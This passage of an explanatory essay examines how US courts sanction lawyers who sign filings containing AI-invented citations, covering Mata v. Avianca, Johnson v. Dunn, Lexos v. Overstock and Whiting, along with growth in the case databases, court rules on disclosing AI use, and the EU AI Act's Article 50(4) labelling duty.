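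In 1989 the Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as "personal, nondelegable" and held that a judge could not penalise the signer's firm as well. The rule has since changed, and a firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. Penalties can include fines, orders to take a specific step and payment of the other side's legal fees if that side asked for sanctions. They must be no greater than needed to deter the signer and others in a similar position.

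Rule 11 doesn't mention AI, but judges have applied it to AI-drafted text. They disagree about how much a signer must have known. Most ask only whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the paper. But the federal appeals court for New York requires proof of bad faith when a judge raises the problem without a request from the other side and the lawyer has no chance to withdraw the paper.

### Mata v. Avianca

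*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first such case to become widely known. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise in the federal court in Manhattan, so his colleague Peter LoDuca formally took over the case while Schwartz kept doing all the substantive legal work. Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several of the cases he cited. LoDuca signed and filed the document containing those citations on March 1, 2023.

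Neither LoDuca nor Schwartz had checked the citations. According to Inner City Press's (2023) notes from the hearing, Judge Kevin Castel asked LoDuca whether he had read any of the cases. LoDuca said no and explained that he had relied on Schwartz.

After Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, the two men defended them and supplied the text of the supposed decisions, which also came from ChatGPT. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had sworn to things he knew nothing about and had asked for more time by claiming Schwartz's vacation as his own. Schwartz had ignored signs that the cases were fake and had misled the court about how he used ChatGPT. Castel held both lawyers and their firm jointly responsible for a $5,000 penalty, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion.

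Castel saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys". Much of his opinion is about the cover-up, so it leaves some doubt about what would happen to a lawyer who trusted a colleague and admitted the mistake at once.

### Johnson v. Dunn

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a prisoner named Frankie Johnson sued a former head of the state's prison system, who was represented by the law firm Butler Snow. Johnson's side noticed that two of the firm's motions contained five false citations, and the firm's lawyers admitted it at once.

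| Who | Part in the motions | Checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Reeves, partner | Added the citations from ChatGPT | None | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the state bar |
| William Cranford | Drafted, signed and filed both motions | Read Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors | The same |
| William Lunsford, head of the practice group | Let Cranford use his name on both | Skimmed one motion, did not read the other | The same |
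| Daniel Chism, associate | Received drafts by email; his name was on one motion | None | Released |
| Lynette Potter | None; Cranford put her name on one motion by mistake | None | Released |
| Butler Snow | Had warned its lawyers and required permission to use ChatGPT | Required full checks of AI research | Released |

Reeves asked Judge Anna Manasco to punish only him. She gave Cranford and Lunsford the same penalty, although neither had known about ChatGPT. Cranford could have found the problem by looking up a single citation, and Lunsford told her he did not ask anyone on his team to check citations that a colleague had added. She also required all three to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every case they were working on.

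Like kody-w, Chism and Potter were named on work they had not taken part in. Manasco looked into how the names got there before deciding what they meant. Lunsford had allowed Cranford to use his name, but Manasco saw no sign that Chism had, and Potter's name was a mistake.

Rule 11 did not apply to either motion, because it excludes motions about discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence. Manasco thought this gap in the rule was an accident. She relied instead on a court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and found that making no effort to check met that standard. The gap may have helped Butler Snow, because Rule 11 would normally have made the firm share responsibility, while inherent power let her judge the firm on its own conduct.

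### Five signatures in Kansas

Rule 11 applied in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas. In July 2025, five lawyers for Lexos, a company with patents on changing a cursor's image, put their names to two briefs that contained invented quotations, a nonexistent case and real cases that did not support Lexos's argument. One of the five, Sandeep Seth, had used ChatGPT and had told it to act as a judge and write an order in Lexos's favour, with case law.

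Judge Julie Robinson publicly admonished all five on February 2, 2026. The other penalties depended on what each had done:

| Lawyer | Part in the two briefs | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seth, outside co-counsel | Wrote most of the text and did not check ChatGPT's citations | $5,000 fine, removal from the case, duty to report himself to the bar and describe new procedures |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Read neither | $3,000 fine, new procedures at his firm |
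| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel | Read neither; was abroad on vacation | $3,000 fine |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read both on the day they were due and filed them, but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
| Michael Doell, associate | Wrote other passages and made small edits to Seth's | None |

Joe and Kula pointed out that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth. Robinson replied that a ban without training, enforcement or checking was inadequate, and that it did not bind a co-counsel from another firm. On their own liability, Robinson said that "they did not have to sign the documents".

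That was less true of Cooper. The court does not let lawyers from other states file papers themselves, so a Kansas lawyer has to sign too and take a meaningful part in the case. Cooper could have refused, but the briefs were due that day. His fine was a third of Joe's and Kula's. Robinson gave him credit for admitting his duty, changing his firm's policy and giving up work as local counsel for a year, none of which Joe and Kula had done. The smaller fine is therefore only weak evidence that reading a brief without checking it reduces the penalty.

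Doell had also broken the rule, but Robinson released him from further sanctions because he was the most junior lawyer on the case, his superiors had not supervised the work, and nobody expected him to question a co-counsel with 30 years' experience. The decision partly addresses Elish's worry about people who take the blame for systems they do not control.

### Signing a colleague's AI-drafted work

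Courts have fairly consistently held that a lawyer who signs what a colleague produced with AI can't use ignorance of the AI as a defence, since the signer promised to make an inquiry and made none. That ignorance does usually reduce the penalty. Robinson's opinion cites a Wyoming case in which the drafter paid $3,000 and the other signers $1,000 each, and an Oklahoma case with the same two amounts. The Oklahoma judge also imposed a $2,000 fine on a lawyer of record who had not signed, so keeping one's name off the document isn't complete protection.

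Accepting responsibility helps too. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers at fault but fined only two. The third was the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. Manasco's order is the main exception to the lighter treatment of signers, and she applied a different legal test.

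A court can also hold a signer to account without knowing who or what wrote the text. *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee* (Bush, March 2026) describes more than two dozen fake citations and false statements in appeal briefs by two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. The appeals court had ordered them to say who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. They refused to answer and called the order void. The court fined them without finding that AI was involved, because no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", whatever its source. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), each had to pay $15,000, and together they owed their opponents' legal fees for the appeal and double costs.

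### Do the penalties work?

Manasco doubted that fines deter anyone. If they did, she wrote, there "would not be so many cases to cite". The best-known count of these cases is a database by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded 149 cases on June 9, 2025 and 690 on December 16. By October 10, 2026 there were 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that.

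Britain has far fewer recorded cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 by late October, including suspected ones.

These numbers are enough to reject the idea that enforced signatures have stopped the problem, but not to determine whether it would be worse without them. Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list omits fake citations that nobody notices and those that lawyers fix before a judge writes about them. Decisions also come well after the filings they concern. Lexos's lawyers filed the Kansas briefs seven months before Robinson ruled and two weeks before Manasco's order came out, so the briefs can't be used to judge that order's effect.

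The most important missing figure is the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody has reliably counted. If that number doubled while the database's daily growth rose by three quarters, the risk per AI-assisted filing could have fallen slightly.

The total is also a weaker measure of lawyers' conduct than it seems. In an October 2025 analysis of the database, quoted by Willison, Riana Pfefferkorn found that people without a lawyer accounted for most of the American cases. They also sign under Rule 11, but they have no law licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*.

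Evidence about particular lawyers is mixed. Reeves's firm had warned its staff about invented text in June 2023, and he knew he was breaking its policy. After his mistake, 28 lawyers from another firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by the Butler Snow lawyers and found no other fabrications. His lapse was apparently rare, and such lapses are hard to prevent with the threat of a fine.

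Enforcement changed what the firms said they would do. Butler Snow promised to check every authority before filing, and Cooper's firm began drafting a rule that its lawyers must check citations when they act as local counsel. The firms made these promises to a judge who was deciding on a penalty, but the promises address the cause of the errors and extend the work of checking to people who have not made a mistake yet.

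Penalties have become heavier in some courts. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose filings led the judge to end the case with a ruling against his side. He then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed the false citations. If larger penalties work, the effect should appear first among lawyers, so counting their false citations separately from those of people representing themselves would be a better test than the total.

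### Must a filing disclose AI?

Rule 11 doesn't require anyone to disclose AI use. Some judges and courts have added requirements of their own, and these differ a good deal:

| Court or judge | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Judge Michael Baylson, Pennsylvania (2023) | Disclose any use of AI in preparing the filing, and certify that every citation is accurate |
| Western District of North Carolina (2024) | Certify that nobody used AI for research, except tools built into standard legal databases, and that someone checked every citation |
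| Eastern District of Texas (2023) | Check anything a computer generated; no disclosure |
| Federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi | None: it proposed a certificate in 2023 and dropped the idea in 2024 |

A rule about "any use" of AI, like the kernel's tag, leaves it unclear where use begins. Social Science Space notes that even Grammarly, a proofreading program, appears among the tools in recorded incidents. North Carolina's exception for legal databases covers AI tools that can also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that leading AI research tools of this kind gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools may have improved since, but a lawyer could have used one, truthfully signed the certificate's statement about AI, and still have needed to catch a fake citation.

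Even without the certificate it dropped, the appeals court ordered a lawyer in February 2026 to pay $2,500 for an unchecked reply brief that AI had largely written, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reports. UNC Law Library describes a newer approach in one state, whose rules will require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This requirement covers what the court needs to know, and because it applies to every filing, nobody can avoid it by not disclosing AI use.

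Disclosure would have been more useful inside the legal team. Seth did not tell his co-counsel that he had used ChatGPT. If he had, Cooper would have had a reason to look up the citations the afternoon he received the briefs, before the court or Overstock saw them.

### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Court rules cover only what people file in court. For text that people publish, the European Union's AI Act links disclosure to responsibility directly. Under Article 50(4), an organisation or professional who uses an AI system must disclose that a text is artificially generated or manipulated if both of these are true:

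- an AI system generated or manipulated the text;
- the publication's purpose is to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The duty does not apply if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a "natural or legal person" holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. It also does not apply to uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

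If a local newspaper has a model write up council meetings, the reports need no label as long as an editor reviews each one and the newspaper's owner holds editorial responsibility. They need a label if they are published online automatically without review, even though the owner still holds that responsibility. They also need one if a volunteer reviews them for a website for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. The duty does not cover novels or private letters. A different part of Article 50(4) covers realistic fake images, audio and video, and editorial review does not remove the duty to disclose there.

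The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date. Breaching the duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

The exemption gives publishers a good reason to have someone read AI-written text before it goes out, but it requires less of that person than Rule 11 does of a lawyer. The article sets no standard for how thorough the review must be, and the responsible party can be a company, which is at most a guarantor in Smith's sense. An editor who spends ten seconds on each council report might satisfy the wording and still miss an invented quotation.

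When a report has no label, readers also can't tell whether a journalist wrote it, a model wrote it and an editor approved it, or the publisher ignored the law. The article does not require the responsible person's name to appear beside the text either. Other EU law requires commercial websites to give a name and contact details, so a reader who spots the invented quotation should at least be able to find out where to complain.
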